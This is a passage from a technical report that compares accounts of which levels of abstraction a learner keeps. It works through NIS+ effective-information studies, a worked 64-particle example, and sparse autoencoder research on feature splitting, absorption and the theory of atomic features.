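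Yang and colleagues built a neural network, NIS+ (Neural Information Squeezer Plus), that learns the coarse-graining from data. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder compresses the micro state into q numbers, the macro state.
2. A second network predicts the next macro state.
3. A decoder turns that prediction back into a micro state.

Training maximizes the effective information of the second stage, averaged over the q numbers, while keeping the decoded prediction close to what happened. Without the requirement to predict accurately, the network could learn a trivial macro state. Training also gives extra weight to rare macro states, to imitate an experimenter who sets each macro state equally often.

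The researchers tested it on 16 boids in two groups, set to turn at different rates. The input was 64 numbers, the position and velocity of every boid. Emergence, the effective information at the macro level minus that at the micro level, was greatest with eight macro variables. Four depended mainly on the first group and four on the second, so the network had found the groups without group labels. Four numbers would be enough for a group's average position and velocity, but the study doesn't show that the network used them for this. Each variable depended most on two position coordinates, so the network may have tracked a few boids instead of averaging over the whole group.

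When the researchers added errors to the measurements, emergence rose at first, because coarse-graining can filter out such errors. But emergence fell when they added random turns to the boids' behaviour, because the flocks began to break up. The researchers treat results as unreliable once the average prediction error exceeds 0.3 standard deviations.

Emergence can rise without the macro level becoming more predictable. In another test, on a simulated epidemic, measurement errors lowered effective information at both levels, but emergence rose because the micro level lost information faster.

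### Which interventions count?

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues object to effective information because it assumes that every state is equally likely, so it can give weight to transitions that the system never makes. With the states' actual probabilities, coarse-graining can never increase the mutual information between present and future.

In the eight-state example, the whole gain in effective information comes from changing how often each state is set, not from removing the random jumps. An experimenter who sets each micro state equally often selects the eighth one time in eight. After the merger, the experimenter selects it half of the time. If the experimenter had also selected it half of the time at the micro level, the effective information there would have been 1 bit too.

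Defenders reply that the measure is meant to be independent of the observed frequencies. Balduzzi argues that emergence should depend on a system's mechanism, not on the observer's predictive model. Yang and colleagues add that a learner trained on the observed frequencies may learn patterns specific to its data instead of the underlying rules. Their boids experiment provides some support. They trained the network on flocks that started within a small circle, then tested it on flocks that started further out. At every distance they tried, it made smaller errors than an earlier version that did not maximize effective information.

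The NIS+ paper also responds to Eberhardt and Lee's criticism that maximizing effective information can give ambiguous results and a macro level that disagrees with the micro level. The levels disagree when coarse-graining the present and then predicting gives a different answer from predicting in full detail and then coarse-graining. NIS+ keeps the two answers close by limiting prediction error.

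These replies justify looking beyond the observed frequencies, but they give no particular reason to use equal frequencies. For continuous quantities, "equally often" depends on the scale. Setting every speed of a molecule equally often does not set every kinetic energy equally often, because energy grows with the square of speed. In NIS+, the encoder determines the scale. Closure is less vulnerable to this objection, since the count of molecules in the Ehrenfest gas remains closed however often each arrangement occurs.

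### What to expect as storage grows

If a learner keeps only closed levels, its representation should change in steps as its storage grows. In the network of communities, it would first record the size of the walker's community, then the community itself and finally the exact node. It would not settle on an unclosed grouping in between. At each step, it could still work out the coarser levels from the finer one. Unlike the task account's prediction, this one doesn't depend on the target.

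None of these studies directly tests the self-prediction account. Yang and colleagues come closest, since they varied the number of macro variables. But they set each number in advance and trained the network to maximize effective information, which is not an ordinary learner's objective.

The account also has no rule for when growth should stop. The complete micro state is always closed, so a learner with enough room could keep everything. In the Ehrenfest gas, the full list of locations has an entropy of 40 bits, while the count has about 3.7. A learner with 5 bits available has a clear reason to prefer the count, but one with 50 does not.

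Closure also doesn't guarantee that a level is worth keeping. Suppose a learner has room for only one bit about the gas. The parity of the count is closed, because it changes with every move, and it has a Ψ of 1 bit. But it gives almost no information about how full either chamber is, and a single threshold unit can't compute it. The majority bit is easy to compute and stays the same in about 87 per cent of moves, though it isn't closed. If the task is to say which chamber is fuller, the learner should keep the majority bit rather than the parity.

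Brain scans of 830 people watching a film clip show a similar conflict in real data. Yang and colleagues found that emergence was highest when NIS+ had one macro variable and negative when it had 27, but that it predicted brain activity over several steps better with 27. They suggest that the 27-variable version had overfitted. This is a weak explanation, because they measured the errors on people whose scans they had not used in training. A learner trying to predict the scans would have had good reason to keep the 27 variables.

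Closure should matter most to a learner that has to run its stored state forward for many steps without new observations, because any missing detail adds to the error at each step. A learner that sees every particle at each step can correct its forecasts, so it loses much less by keeping a level that isn't closed.

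## One small world in which the accounts disagree

The 64-particle world is small enough that we can calculate exactly what each account predicts. We made this comparison for this report, and it shows what the accounts imply, not how a trained network behaves.

The learner describes each sample with 1, 8 or 64 on-off units and chooses whether they represent G, the cluster bits or the particles, which are the planted variables. It sees only the particles, but a majority vote among the particles in a cluster recovers that cluster's bit with an error of about 0.3 per cent, and a vote among the eight clusters recovers G about as well. The figures below are therefore calculated as if the learner could read G and the cluster bits directly.

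### Two tasks, two sequences

Suppose the task is to report the bit of cluster 1. Storing that bit takes one unit and answers the question, whereas G carries only 0.531 bits of information about it. More units can't improve the answer, so the task account predicts that the learner will store only that bit at every budget.

Now suppose the task is to predict every particle. The score of a stored description Z is the information it carries about each particle, added up:

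I(X₁;Z) + … + I(X₆₄;Z)

| Stored description | Units | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One particle | 1 | 10.2 |
| One cluster bit | 1 | 15.4 |
| G | 1 | 20.5 |
| One particle from each cluster | 8 | 30.5 |
| Eight cluster bits | 8 | 34.0 |
| All particles | 64 | 64 |

With one unit, the macro variable G is the best choice because it carries 0.320 bits about each particle. A cluster bit carries 0.531 bits about each of its own eight particles but only 0.198 about each of the other 56. With eight units, the meso-level cluster bits are best, and with 64 the learner can copy all 64 particles at the micro level.

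Between these budgets, the best choice changes less neatly. With two units, G and one cluster bit (22.2) beat two cluster bits (20.4). With three units, three cluster bits (24.2) beat G and two cluster bits (23.9), because the majority of three clusters already gives G with an error of 2.8 per cent. By 16 units, two particles from every cluster (38.5) beat the eight cluster bits plus one particle from each cluster (37.7). The learner can therefore stop storing a coarse bit and still work it out from what it has kept.

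A learner free to invent its own code could do slightly better than eight cluster bits. Of the 256 possible cluster patterns, 70 are four-four splits, which together occur in only 0.46 per cent of samples. The learner could use most of those 70 patterns to record details of common samples instead.

A learner penalized for storage behaves differently from one with a fixed quota. Suppose that it stores each planted bit whole or not at all, and that its score is reduced by a fixed penalty for each bit of entropy in its description. When the penalty is above 20.5 points, it stores nothing. Between 20.5 and 3.6 it stores G, below 3.6 it adds all the clusters at once, and below 1 it adds the particles. No penalty makes it store G and just one cluster bit, although that is the better choice for a quota of two units. Larsson and colleagues found the same gap between penalties and quotas in maps.

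### The shortest description stops at the clusters

On the simplicity account, the learner also has to pay for what it stores. If it states each stored bit in full and then encodes the particles, the length per sample is:

stored units + 64 − score

This gives 44.5 bits for G, 38.0 for the eight cluster bits and 64 for the raw particles. All one-unit descriptions take the same amount of storage, so the simplicity account and the task of predicting every particle can't disagree at one unit.

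With eight units, the learner can also read G from the cluster bits and code them given G, which lowers the total to 34.8 bits. The particles have an entropy of about 34.7 bits, so a larger budget can save almost nothing more. As the budget grows, the learner moves from the macro level to the meso level and stays there.

These totals exclude the 158 bits for the grouping, so with fewer than 17 samples the simplicity account still predicts G, even if the learner has 64 units.

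With 64 units, a learner that describes the world briefly and one that copies every particle can hold the same information, arranged differently. The first stores G, along with the clusters that differ from G and the particles that differ from their clusters. The second stores a plain list of all the particles.

### What counts as a part

With the clusters as parts, the redundancy account selects G at every budget. G mediates exactly, and any seven clusters leave only 0.014 bits of uncertainty about it. The eight cluster bits also mediate, but seven clusters leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the eighth. Under the strict form, in which any single cluster must be enough, G fits poorly, with an error of 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, but the eight cluster bits fit far worse, with an error of 3.74 bits.

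When the parts are the particles and any one of them is missing, the answer is the eight cluster bits, with an error of about 0.04 bits. G now fails mediation by 9.8 bits. The two conditions don't cover a learner with fewer than eight units.

In a comment under *natural latents the concepts*, one contributor says that neither form suits everyday concepts. Nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, but a viewer can still recognise one with far more than one atom missing. In the 64-particle world, the case for the macro level is stronger when a latent must be recoverable from fewer particles. If half of every cluster is missing, the learner still gets each cluster bit right about 99 per cent of the time. If only one particle per cluster remains, its error rises to 10 per cent on a cluster bit but is only 2.3 per cent on G.

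Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, offer a measure that covers smaller budgets. They start from total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies of the variables minus their joint entropy. For the 64 particles it is 64 − 34.7 = 29.3 bits. A latent Y explains this much of it:

I(X₁;Y) + … + I(X₆₄;Y) − I(X;Y)

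G explains 19.5 bits, more than any other planted bit. The eight cluster bits together explain essentially all 29.3 bits. A full copy of the particles explains no more, because the subtracted term grows as fast as the sum. The measure therefore favours G with one unit and the clusters with eight. Like the simplicity account, it gives no reason to represent more detail than the clusters.

Their method of stacking one layer of latents on another gives G a much smaller share of the total correlation. G explains two thirds of it as the only latent, but only 3.3 bits as a second layer above the cluster bits, because the first layer has already explained 26.0 bits. The macro level therefore seems to matter less when the learner already has the meso level.

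A learner could also find such levels without help. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) reports a test in which its method perfectly recovered a planted tree of latents, and their values, from data the tree generated. Noise in that test erased values instead of flipping them, which is easier to handle because the learner can see which values are missing.

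### Adding time

Two simple rules for how the world changes lead the self-prediction account to different answers.

Under the first rule, only G persists, keeping its value with probability 0.9 at each step. The world then redraws the clusters from G and the particles from their clusters. G is closed and carries 0.198 bits about the next state of any particle, while that particle's present state carries only 0.079. The eight cluster bits also come within 0.01 bits of closure, but they improve a forecast almost entirely by indicating the value of G. The account therefore selects G at every budget.

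Under the second rule, each cluster bit keeps its own value with probability 0.9, regardless of G and the other clusters, and the world redraws only the particles. After ten steps, a cluster bit agrees with the original G only 54 per cent of the time. The clusters now resemble an example from Rosas and colleagues, in which one machine consists of two independent machines that each process their own part of the input. Each cluster bit is closed by itself, and so are all eight together, but the majority of the clusters is not, because its chance of reversing at the next step depends on its size. That chance is 0.3 per cent for a unanimous majority and 19 per cent for a five-three majority (with a coin toss to settle ties). A learner with one unit should keep a cluster bit, but the account doesn't determine which one.

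Redundancy agrees with closure here if the parts are two successive moments, as in Wentworth and Lorell's example of a randomly changing system. They agree closely only when the system changes slowly. The uncertainty about a bit's next value is 0.08 bits if it flips once in a hundred steps on average, and 0.47 bits if it flips once in ten.

### Predictions by budget

The table assumes that storage has at least a small cost, so a learner doesn't keep what it can't use.

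| Account | 1 unit | 8 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: report cluster 1 | Cluster 1's bit | Cluster 1's bit | Cluster 1's bit |
| Task: predict every particle | G | Eight cluster bits | All particles |
| Redundancy: clusters as parts | G | G | G |
| Redundancy: particles as parts, one missing | No prediction | Eight cluster bits | Eight cluster bits |
| Simplicity, with ample data | G | Eight cluster bits, coded given G | Eight cluster bits, coded given G |
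| Self-prediction: only G persists | G | G | G |
| Self-prediction: clusters persist | Any one cluster bit | Eight cluster bits | Eight cluster bits |

A learner with one unit is a poor test, because four of the seven rows predict G. The largest budget is a better one. Genewein and Braun argue that abstraction results from limited capacity, and the second row fits their view, since the abstraction disappears once the learner has room for everything. In the other rows it remains even then. A learner that still organises its storage around clusters when it could store every particle would count against the view that scarce storage is the only reason to abstract.

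### Changing the noise

Removing noise makes the accounts agree. If every cluster always matches G, the macro and meso levels are the same bit. If every particle always matches its cluster, eight cluster bits reproduce all 64 particles, so a learner predicting every particle also stops at eight units.

With more noise between G and the clusters, prediction and redundancy favour different variables. Once a cluster disagrees with G more than about a third of the time, a single cluster bit predicts the particles better than the majority of all eight clusters does. For redundancy with clusters as parts, no candidate is better than G, though one cluster now leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about G. More noise between the clusters and the particles makes the meso level less useful for shortening the description. When particles disagree with their clusters more than about 27 per cent of the time,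 stating the cluster bits takes more space than it saves, and the simplicity account favours G instead.

In this world the macro level fades gradually as noise increases. Worlds with many levels have a sharp threshold. Jain, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation*, study the same process, a bit copied down a tree with random flips, on trees of unlimited depth. If each node has d children, the lowest level still carries usable information about the root, however deep the tree, when the flip probability is below

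(1 − 1/√d)/2

and carries none in the limit when it is above. With eight children the threshold is 32.3 per cent, so flips of 10 per cent are well within the recoverable range.

They also prove that limited memory lowers the threshold. In their model, each node combines the messages from its children and passes one of L possible messages upwards. For any fixed L, there is a range of noise levels at which the data still reveal the root but no such scheme does better than guessing in the limit. A learner that compresses each cluster to a few bits could therefore lose all information about the macro level of a deep world. With only two levels and 10 per cent noise, one bit per cluster is enough.

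The number of values a latent can take also affects whether it can be recovered. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) gives the condition for two-valued labels as dλ² > 1, where d is the number of children per node and λ is 0.8 when labels flip 10 per cent of the time and 0.4 when they flip 30 per cent of the time. At the higher noise level, the root is recoverable only with at least seven children per node. When the number of possible labels grows without limit, the condition becomes dλ > 1, and three children are enough. Replacing G with a many-valued variable could therefore make the macro level much easier to find without changing the rate of copying.

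### Changing the number of clusters

Suppose the 64 particles form two clusters of 32. On the task of predicting every particle, one cluster bit scores 23.3 and G scores 20.5, so the learner starts at the meso level. If we use redundancy to choose the variable, with the clusters as parts, we still get G, with an error of 0.47 bits.

With 32 clusters of two particles, the meso level nearly disappears. Stating all the cluster bits given G takes 15.0 bits and saves only 13.5, so the simplicity account keeps only G. A learner with 32 units predicts the particles better by storing one from each pair (45.1) than by storing the 32 cluster bits (34.0). Redundancy fails as well, because even both particles in a cluster are too few to identify its bit reliably.

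Self-prediction is the exception because, if the cluster bits persist while the particles change, each cluster bit is still closed and the learner can identify it by pooling readings from several moments. Small, long-lived clusters are therefore a good way to distinguish self-prediction from the other three accounts.

Under a different rule of change, closure again agrees with simplicity in the original world. Suppose G stays fixed, and each cluster usually keeps its bit but occasionally redraws it from G. G is then closed, but a single cluster bit is not, because G helps to predict what the bit will change to. The learner should store G first and the clusters later, then stop.

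### Changing the task

The task account's predictions can resemble those of the simplicity account without any change to the world. If the target is all eight cluster bits, G is the best single bit to store (4.2 bits of information in total, against 3.2 for one cluster bit). With eight units, the learner stores the eight cluster bits, and more units would add no information about the target.

The same happens if the designer hides one particle at random and asks the learner to predict it from the other 63. G carries 0.32 bits about the hidden particle. The eight cluster bits carry 0.53, as does the full list of 63 visible particles, so copying the list gains nothing. Both accounts therefore predict that a learner will stop at the clusters on this task. To tell the accounts apart, the designer has to ask the learner to reproduce all 64 particles, give it room to store them, and set the penalty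 on storage low enough that a full copy is worthwhile.

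## Does a larger dictionary replace coarse features or add fine ones?

In the 64-particle world, a learner predicting every particle replaced its coarse description with a finer one as it gained capacity, while a learner seeking the shortest description kept its coarse description and added detail.

The best measurements of this choice in trained networks come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers can train a small SAE and a large one on the same network and check whether the small one's features reappear in the large one. These studies enlarge the SAE's dictionary while the network stays the same.

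Most of these studies also differ from the 64-particle world in using a taxonomic hierarchy, where classes contain subclasses, as pets include cats and dogs. The 64-particle world is compositional, because its clusters are wholes made of parts. In a taxonomy the child implies the parent, since every text about a pet cat is also about a pet, but in the 64-particle world a cluster bit is only evidence about G.

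### Why a sparse dictionary loses the parent

An SAE approximates a network's activations as a sum of dictionary entries:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry has a fixed direction d and a nonnegative strength z that depends on the input. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping most strengths at zero. One common design penalizes the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). Another, TopK, allows at most k entries to be active on any input. A researcher can therefore change a TopK SAE's dictionary size, m, independently of k.

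Suppose a network represents a text about a cat as the sum of a "pet" direction and a "cat" direction, which are at right angles and each have strength 1. It represents a text about a dog in the same way, with a "dog" direction instead of "cat". A dictionary with separate entries for pet, cat and dog needs two active entries for each text, while one with only the mixed entries "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" needs one. The L1 penalty is also lower with the mixed entries, because the separate strengths add up to 2 while the combined vector has length √2 (about 1.41). *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both designs favour mixed entries whenever the reconstructions are equally good.

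The dictionary of mixed entries has no entry that is active on all pet texts and only those. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023. In a typical case, separate features for algebra, geometry and so on replace a "mathematics" feature. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. An entry for words that start with S might stay inactive on "short" and "small" because more specific entries already cover those words. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the subclasses is "none of the others".

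This pressure differs from the one in the simplicity account. Once a code specifies that a text is about a pet cat, it needs no further bits to specify that the text is about a pet. An SAE penalizes both entries in full, so it can drop a parent that the shortest description would keep.

### When the children disappear instead

A charge on active entries can also remove the fine level. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens in a model where one text can involve several children of the same parent. Each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a private part of length α. With n children active and a charge of λ for each active entry, the costs are:

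| Dictionary | Active entries | Reconstruction error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per child | n | 0 | λn |
| Parent only | 1 | α²n | λ + α²n |

Using the parent alone gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²n/(n − 1). The threshold is 2α² for two active children and 1.25α² for five. With one active child there is no threshold, because both dictionaries use one entry and only the child's entry gives no error. Sparse dictionaries therefore tend to lose the parent when children appear one at a time, and may lose the children when several appear together. Zhang and colleagues call the second outcome absorption too, although Chanin and colleagues described the reverse.

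The formula matched the simulated switching point to within 15 per cent for all 30 combinations of family size and α. That test compared the two pure dictionaries directly, so it checked the calculation but not what an SAE learns. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept the parent alongside private parts of the children. Training can thus produce a mixture, which a comparison of only the two pure dictionaries doesn't cover.

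Zhang and colleagues also examined SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns from the WordNet database. The balance between parent and child directions varied across families in the predicted order. On families they had not used to develop the measures, the correlations were −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, but they used a different measure for each layer. Pushing the network's activations along the parent direction shifted its output towards the parent category, but pushing along a child direction had the same median effect. The results support a shared family structure more clearly than a separate parent level.

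### A planted dictionary of 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 planted features so that researchers can count the features an SAE misses. On average, 34 features are active in each sample. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.

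The benchmark's recommended dictionary size is 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models always have fewer entries than there are features to represent. The top three levels of the trees contain 2,688 features and the bottom level contains 8,192. A dictionary of 4,096 entries therefore has room for the coarser levels but not for all the finest features.

In the benchmark's comparison, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Training makes their first few entries reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger set, and so on, which encourages the earliest entries to learn general features. Another design, which chooses its active entries one after another, improved its reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between planted directions, without learning the features themselves.

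*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a conflicting ranking on the same benchmark. With k set to 100, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.83 for similarity to the planted directions, and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.38, the lowest of four designs. With k set to 20, they scored 0.64 and 0.31. The two studies used different similarity scores and mostly different values of k, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include ordinary TopK in their comparison. It is not yet clear whether a design that favours general features recovers a planted hierarchy better.

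*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses this planted dictionary to check whether the scores that researchers apply to real SAEs rise with true quality. The comparisons above don't settle the dispute about coarse features, because they vary the design and the number of active entries but don't show what happens to the parents as the dictionary grows.

### The theory of atomic features

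Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a large enough dictionary keeps both levels. They start from one postulate about how a network represents a text x:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the network's vector for the text. The columns of A are M fixed directions, and z(x) lists the strength of each. The features in z are the atoms. For any text, at most K strengths are above zero, and the directions are distinct enough that z(x) can be worked out from f(x).

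Theorem 1 states that the atoms are the only efficient way to describe the network exactly, provided that the texts cover every combination of K atoms at sufficiently varied strengths. An exact dictionary needs at least K active entries, and one with fewer than M entries in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once. Intuitively, a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves effort until someone has to describe a tree alone, which takes that word plus another to cancel the sidewalk.

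**Theorem 2**, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m that uses K active entries and has close to the lowest possible error recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms meet the condition. The dictionary should therefore gain atoms in order of how common they are, without losing the earlier ones. A parent is at least as common as any of its children, so the coarse level should usually come first and stay.

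The guarantee is weak in practice. If the share of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles that number. The theorem also assumes that every atom sometimes appears without any other given atom, which is false for a child atom because it never appears without its parent.

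**Theorem 3** removes that obstacle for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The dictionary recovers all three members if the family's share of texts satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C × T(⌊m/3⌋)

T is now the sum of the shares of all families except the ⌊m/3⌋ most common, since each family needs three entries. An atom counts as recovered if some entry is active on almost the same texts. The directions are not unique, because moving part of the parent's direction into or out of a child's direction can leave the total unchanged.

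The theory allows a parent to vanish for a while. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the number of entries available for the pet family:

| Entries for the family | What they represent | Is one active on every pet text? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly pet, with a little cat and dog | Yes |
| 2 | Pet + cat; pet + dog | No |
| 3 | Pet; cat; dog | Yes |

They call the middle stage mesoscale feature splitting and predict that parents lost at middling sizes will return at larger ones.

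In the example, every strength is 1, so the two mixed entries already reconstruct both texts perfectly and a third would not improve the reconstruction. The parent returns in Theorem 3 because the theorem assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. If these strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only one mixed entry can be active on each text, even the best pair leaves an eighth of the vectors' average squared length unexplained. Separate entries for pet, cat and dog reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but they need two active entries per text.

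A penalty for each active entry can still favour the mixed pair, however large the dictionary is. This may explain why *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches the opposite conclusion from Theorem 3, which allows as many active entries as the data require and gives no benefit for using fewer. The paper finds that a parent and child are unstable as separate features unless their directions are identical, so an optimal dictionary will not contain them. Splitting or absorption makes the features stable.

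### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They raised k with dictionary size, from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the two largest.

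To measure persistence, they looked for entries with a match in every larger dictionary. Two entries could match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). At size 4,096, 72.6 per cent of Gemini entries and 69.4 per cent of Nemotron entries persisted. Other sizes did less well, and a comparison with SAEs retrained from a different random start helps to explain why:

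| Gemini dictionary size | Entries that persist at every larger size | Entries that match after retraining at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 54.5% |

In the dictionary with 32,768 entries, nearly half of the entries depend on the random start, so we wouldn't expect them to persist. The entries in the 512-entry dictionary are very repeatable, yet two fifths of them have no match in at least one larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries therefore do replace some of the entries in the smallest ones, and those entries are likely to be broad.

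The matching rule is also loose enough that a parent that had split could still count as persistent. For example, if the directions for pet and cat are at right angles, the mixed direction "pet + cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with pet. Peng and colleagues repeated the test by comparing when entries were active, which is a better check for splitting. By this measure, persistence at size 4,096 was 59.7 per cent for Gemini and 66.4 per cent for Nemotron.

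Common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 entries, a randomly chosen persistent entry was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. Larger dictionaries had about as many common features as smaller ones, but more rare ones. By contrast, an ordinary clustering method made all its clusters smaller when set to produce more of them.

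The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms common to both. Across five collections of text, pairs of SAE dictionaries with 16,384 entries each shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. The corresponding figure for principal components was at most 15 per cent. Eight of the ten pairs of collections had some text in common, which may have inflated the top of the SAE range. But this overlap alone does not explain the difference, because the principal components came from the same collections.

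The most direct test of coarse and fine levels used three labelled hierarchies:

- **Word beginnings.** There were 26 single letters and 216 two-letter combinations.
- **Cities.** The categories were six continents and 87 countries.
- **Species.** The categories ran through six levels, from four kingdoms to 43 genera.

For each category, Peng and colleagues used half of the data to choose the entry that identified it best. They then scored that entry on the other half with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the entry misses members of the category or responds to other things. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 entries. If larger dictionaries replaced coarse features with fine ones, the scores for continents and kingdoms should have fallen as the dictionary grew.

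A larger dictionary offers more candidates for each category, which makes a good match easier to find. But the two largest dictionaries had the highest k, which could also explain their scores.

### Which limit hides the parent?

The clearest example of a parent that vanishes and returns is an entry for words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best Gemini entry for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings:

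| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, separate entries cover most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The entry for "a" is inactive on many of those words, which is called absorption, leaving it with the remaining words, including those beginning with "ah". The largest dictionary has an entry for "a" that covers nearly all words beginning with "a", and separate entries for "ab", "ap", "as" and "ah".

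This looks like the predicted return of a lost parent, but k also rose from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 for the smaller dictionaries as well, the loss and return disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active entries. However, they retrained only sizes 512, 4,096 and 32,768, so they would have missed the loss if the parent vanished only at around 2,048, where the original loss was severe.

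The best reading of this evidence is that a tight limit on active entries hides the parent feature, and that a larger dictionary does not necessarily do so. The evidence is stronger for the claim that coarse and fine features can coexist than for the claim that dictionary size alone removes a parent feature and then restores it.

Raising k everywhere does not fully solve the problem. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 entries, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced persistence from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent. The right number of active entries depends on K, which nobody knows for a real network, and on how many of the atoms the dictionary can hold.

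Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher sets K. Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 independent atoms in one world and 1,024 families of a parent and two children in another. Each sample had eight active atoms, and they trained SAEs with k between 1 and 32. When k was much too low, mainly the pattern of when entries were active failed to persist, and their directions persisted better.

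In the world of families, 92 to 99 per cent of entries kept their activity patterns as the dictionary grew, when k was set to the correct value of 8 and atom frequencies fell moderately steeply. Directions were less stable, with 61.5 per cent persisting from the smallest dictionary (128 entries) and 91.8 per cent from the one with 2,048. This fits the pets example, in which an entry for the whole family contains a little of each child. A larger dictionary can remove those traces while the entry stays active on the same samples.

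The simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than Theorem 2 guarantees and tolerated some error in k. But the synthetic worlds were designed to satisfy the postulate, so these results show that training can find atoms when they exist, not that a language model is built from them.

### Are there fixed units to find?

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single correct list of features that every good SAE would discover. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that separately trained SAEs break down the same activations in inconsistent ways, and they consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists.

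The results from the embedding models support part of each view. A core of common features recurs across sizes, datasets and random starts, which would be surprising if every dictionary were an arbitrary choice. The objection still has force outside that core. Almost half of the 32,768 entries in one Gemini SAE had no match in a second training run, which is a problem for anyone who treats one dictionary's entries as the network's own concepts. Defenders of the atomic theory can reply that the unmatched entries are atoms too rare for a dictionary of that size to recover reliably. This is consistent with the theorem, but it would be more convincing if those entries became repeatable in a larger dictionary.

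Some broad entries don't represent a coarser level of description. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 entries, one entry responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The dictionary of 131,072 entries had a separate entry for each. It replaced the broad entry without losing a coarse category, so counting the broad entries that vanish would overstate how much of the macro level disappears.

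False parents cause the opposite error. Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other one is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this rule is too loose. One of their features was active on a fifth of all tokens (words and pieces of words) and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of most other features. Another responded mainly to times, such as "today" and "morning", but qualified as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. They also require both features' directions to point towards the child's concept.

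Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Their rule ignores weak activity and rejects parents that are active on more than a fifth of all texts, which should remove the worst coincidences. The rule doesn't compare the parent's direction with the child's, so some of the remaining pairs may be coincidences.

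Cao and colleagues also build a tree into the SAE, so that a child can be active only when its parent is. In their tests, this design found more coherent parent-child pairs than others and was competitive on splitting and absorption. Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary unstructured and instead add a penalty for spreading one feature over several entries with similar directions. Their guarantee requires the parent to appear often without the child, so it doesn't cover parents that never appear alone, like those in Theorem 3. Peng and colleagues suggest that such additions are less necessary in large ordinary SAEs with a suitable k. A hierarchy found in an ordinary SAE is also better evidence about the network, because nobody built it into the SAE.

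A planted dictionary could distinguish between the two views of growth. Using the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, a researcher could increase the dictionary from 512 entries to 16,384 while allowing about 34 active entries. The atomic theory predicts that the top levels of the trees will still have their own entries in the largest dictionary, which would not happen if features only become finer. The benchmark's activations come from a formula, so this test would not show how a network's own size affects its levels. To test that, researchers have to train networks of different sizes on a planted hierarchy, such as percolation data.

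## Which level neural networks learn first, and what size and data change

Two familiar pictures of learning put the levels in opposite orders. In one, the learner starts with broad categories and divides them into narrower ones, as a child may tell animals from plants long before telling salmon from trout. In the other, the learner starts with small parts and combines them into larger ones, as a vision system may detect edges before eyes and eyes before faces.

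We might expect networks to learn a taxonomic hierarchy, such as animals and salmon, from the top down, because they always have at least as many examples of the broad category as of the narrow one. A compositional hierarchy, such as edges and faces, might be learned from the bottom up, since a network can detect a face only through its parts. Experiments on planted worlds partly support this, but the order also depends on the target and on how strongly each level correlates with it.

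### A world built from random rules

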